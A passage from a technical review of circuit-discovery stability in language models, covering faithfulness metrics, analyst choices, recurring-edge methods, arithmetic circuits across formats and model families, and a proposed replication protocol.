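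The overlap data don't fully support this conclusion, for the reason Makou and colleagues demonstrate. Low overlap would be stronger evidence of separate mechanisms if each template's circuit also failed on the other templates. Wu and colleagues report one such case, in which a patch meant to encourage plural verbs, applied to a circuit found on one sentence, encouraged singular verbs in another. For arithmetic, researchers should search for circuits separately on "34+52=" and "The sum of 34 and 52 is" before pooling them, because a pooled average can hide two different circuits.

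Their third kind is sample-wise variance, in which even a good circuit can get extreme faithfulness scores on a few prompts. They attribute most extreme scores to division by a small change in the full model's output. If switching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes the full model's output by 5 units and the circuit's by 4, faithfulness is 0.8. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2 units. Reporting this difference for each prompt, rather than the ratio, avoids the problem.

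### Choices made by the analyst

The settings of a circuit search can affect the result more than the data does. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. One returned a circuit of 10 edges and another a circuit of 28, and the reported overlap index of 0.086 implies that they shared three. Yet both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts. On the name task, two configurations shared only one edge, but both circuits matched the model poorly, disagreeing with it on more than two thirds of prompts.

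The preprint *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines whether two competent analysts would file the same account of a system under the EU's AI Act. Mahale studied one model, GPT-2 small, on one task, the name task, and varied seven choices together, including the search method, replacement value, measure, size threshold and sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 returned a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is.

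Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers, and the second most common was that it is mainly in late layers. The choice of measure had the most influence, but even with the measure fixed, 59.4% of pairs led to different statements. Changing only the sample of prompts made almost no difference to these coarse statements.

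Much of the disagreement arises because the circuits varied in size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27.46% of pairs, compared with 42.30% for size-matched random circuits. Mahale therefore concludes that the circuits carry information but are not stable enough to file. Both percentages average over very different cases, as the share of differing pairs at four sizes shows.

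| Edges in the circuit | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A large random circuit touches every head and MLP, so it always leads to the same statement. Discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones only at sizes up to 200 edges, and pairs of ten-edge circuits make up just over half of same-size pairs. The advantage over random circuits therefore depends mainly on very small circuits.

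The study also measured edge overlap and found a median Jaccard index of only 0.04. But nearly four fifths of the pairs compare circuits of different sizes, which limits how high the index can be. For example, a 10-edge circuit can't score above 0.001 against one with 10,000 edges.

Mahale recorded which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, barely more than the roughly 59.7% expected from circuits with the same accuracies but independent errors, so Cohen's kappa was close to zero (0.0146). Mahale takes this as evidence against different circuits being interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

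That evidence is weaker than it looks for the smallest circuits, whose accuracy was about 0.51. If the task is to choose between two names, their answers were nearly random, and random answers agree only by chance. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits, whose accuracy reached 0.95, so even accurate circuits made their mistakes on different prompts. Makou and colleagues used one search method and one threshold per model, and their circuits kept most of the model's accuracy. The two results are compatible if working circuits do the same thing on ordinary prompts and differ mainly in their errors.

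### Keeping the edges that recur

One remedy is to run the search under several settings and trust only what keeps coming back. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, scores each edge by

s(edge) = number of settings that keep the edge / number of settings

Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Those with a score of at least 0.5 are alternatives worth reporting, and the method treats the rest as noise. The settings must not be nested, so no setting should keep only a subset of what another keeps. If they are nested, the core is just the smallest circuit, and the comparison adds nothing. Parekh avoids this by combining a strict limit on components with a loose limit on edges in some settings, and doing the reverse in others.

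On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that at least one setting kept. A patching test on 20 prompts copied components from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the logits shifted towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the core's components, 34.2 for all the components that at least one setting kept, 6.8 for random components and 1.6 for components matched on influence. The matched components oddly had less effect than random ones, which makes this control hard to interpret.

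The method varies only the pruning thresholds and starts from a single attribution graph for each prompt, so it can't show whether an edge would still appear with new data, another search method or another replacement value. The tests also used small models and short factual prompts, only some of which involved arithmetic.

Redundancy is another problem for this approach. In the either-circuit, a search that returns neuron A in half the settings and neuron B in the other half gives each a score of 0.5. The core then contains neither, although the network needs one of them. A researcher should therefore run the keep-only test again on the core. Makou and colleagues similarly tested the edges common to most of their circuits.

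### Arithmetic in digits and in words

The broadest repetition for arithmetic is *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, a September 2026 preprint by de Varda, Pandey and colleagues. They compared 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same additions and subtractions written in digits and in three languages. For each model and format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest scores at the last position.

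| Format | Median accuracy | Mean Jaccard index with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An index of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit are shared. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would have an index of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuits overlap far more than they would by chance. Naganna and colleagues' transfers between formats in three Llama models also suggest shared neurons.

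The search compares each problem with a sign-flipped version, such as "44+22=" and "44−22=". It looks for neurons that push the model toward the answer it gave to the first rather than the answer it gave to the second. The search uses the model's own answers, so it also works when the model is usually wrong. But it misses neurons that only carry an operand, because the operands are the same in both versions.

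Because the neuron scores are approximations, de Varda and colleagues also ran the actual intervention in all 13 models. While a model read the sign-flipped prompt, they overwrote the digit circuit's neurons with their values from the original prompt and measured how much of the original preference returned. Models more often solved the problems on which more of the preference returned. This relationship held in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format and was significant in 32. It was much stronger than for random neurons matched by layer.

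Each combination then had two correlations with accuracy, one based on the approximate scores and one on real patching. These two correlated at 0.74 across combinations, so the two methods largely agree about where the digit circuit predicts success. This doesn't show that the approximation ranks individual neurons correctly.

Low overlap could also occur because the model often fails at the task, since a circuit found on mostly wrong answers may have little to do with arithmetic. De Varda and colleagues checked this in Llama-3.1-8B with samples in which 80% of answers were correct in every format. Each format's circuit then predicted accuracy in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. This is evidence that the formats share neurons, but as with other patching at the last position, those neurons may hold a finished answer rather than compute it.

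### Longer numbers

In an earlier study, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) asked whether Gemma-2-2b adds long numbers in the same way as short ones. They divided additions into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and patched every attention head on 1,000 pairs of prompts per group. The pattern of important heads differed between problems with equally long operands, problems with a one-digit operand, and the rest. They call these changes algorithmic phase transitions and describe their evidence as preliminary.

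Sun and colleagues left out the MLPs because they thought these mainly retrieve facts, but most later work on arithmetic places the calculation in the MLPs. A follow-up paper, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), included them and compared the rankings of all edges. Groups whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or more formed about five families, which again depended on the relative lengths of the operands. With a cutoff of 0.4, all 64 groups formed a single family, so the number of "algorithms" depends heavily on the cutoff.

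The families do match a difference in behaviour. Gemma-2-2b was more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. But Gemma splits numbers into digits, so longer operands also change where each digit sits in the prompt. Some of the differences may come from how the model finds the right digits rather than how it adds them. Neither study appears to have run one group's circuit on another group's problems. Doing so would help show whether the groups use different methods of addition or different selections of interchangeable parts.

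### Other models

Models that perform equally well can differ internally. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) studied six models that answered at least 98% of questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" correctly. In Qwen2.5-3b, the same two heads in layer 24 had the largest effects for numbers with two, four and eight digits. The outputs of these heads clearly separated true from false statements, but the state entering the layer did not. The other three Qwen models had a similar arrangement at different depths.

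True and false statements were already separate two layers before the head with the largest effect in Llama 3 8B, and at least several layers before it in Gemma 2 9B. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the comparison over more components. The head scores support this for Gemma, where the top two heads scored 0.083 and 0.070, but not for Llama, where they scored 0.232 and 0.090, a sharper contrast than in the largest Qwen model.

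The test for separation also used only the two directions in which the activations varied most, so it could have missed an earlier signal in the Qwen models. The task was comparing numbers rather than adding them. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a head found in one model family has a counterpart in another.

### A minimum protocol

For a claim about addition, a reasonable minimum is to repeat the search as follows:

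1. Draw at least 100 bootstrap samples of the selection prompts and select the components again on each. Methods that average a score over prompts make this cheap, because a researcher can store each prompt's scores and resample those without rerunning the model. A slower search may allow only a few repetitions. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their pipeline and ran three per condition. Five separate samples would give ten pairs to compare.
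2. Search separately on a second wording and on at least two other operand lengths.
3. Change the search method, the replacement value and the circuit size, first one at a time and then in a few combinations. Half and double the original size are sensible alternatives.
4. Repeat the study in at least one model from another family, and compare the stages and the results of the computation tests instead of head numbers.
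5. Run every circuit on held-out prompts from every condition, keeping only the edges that the search selected.
6. Collect the components that recur in most of the runs, and repeat the knockout and keep-only tests on that set.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index across at least 100 bootstrap samples is 0.8 or higher. A paper should report that index with its range, its chance level and the sizes of the circuits. It should also report the share of runs that selected each component, each circuit's accuracy in every condition, and how often pairs of circuits agree on individual problems, along with kappa. It should list all runs, including those that returned no circuit, which were more than half of the runs in Mahale's study.
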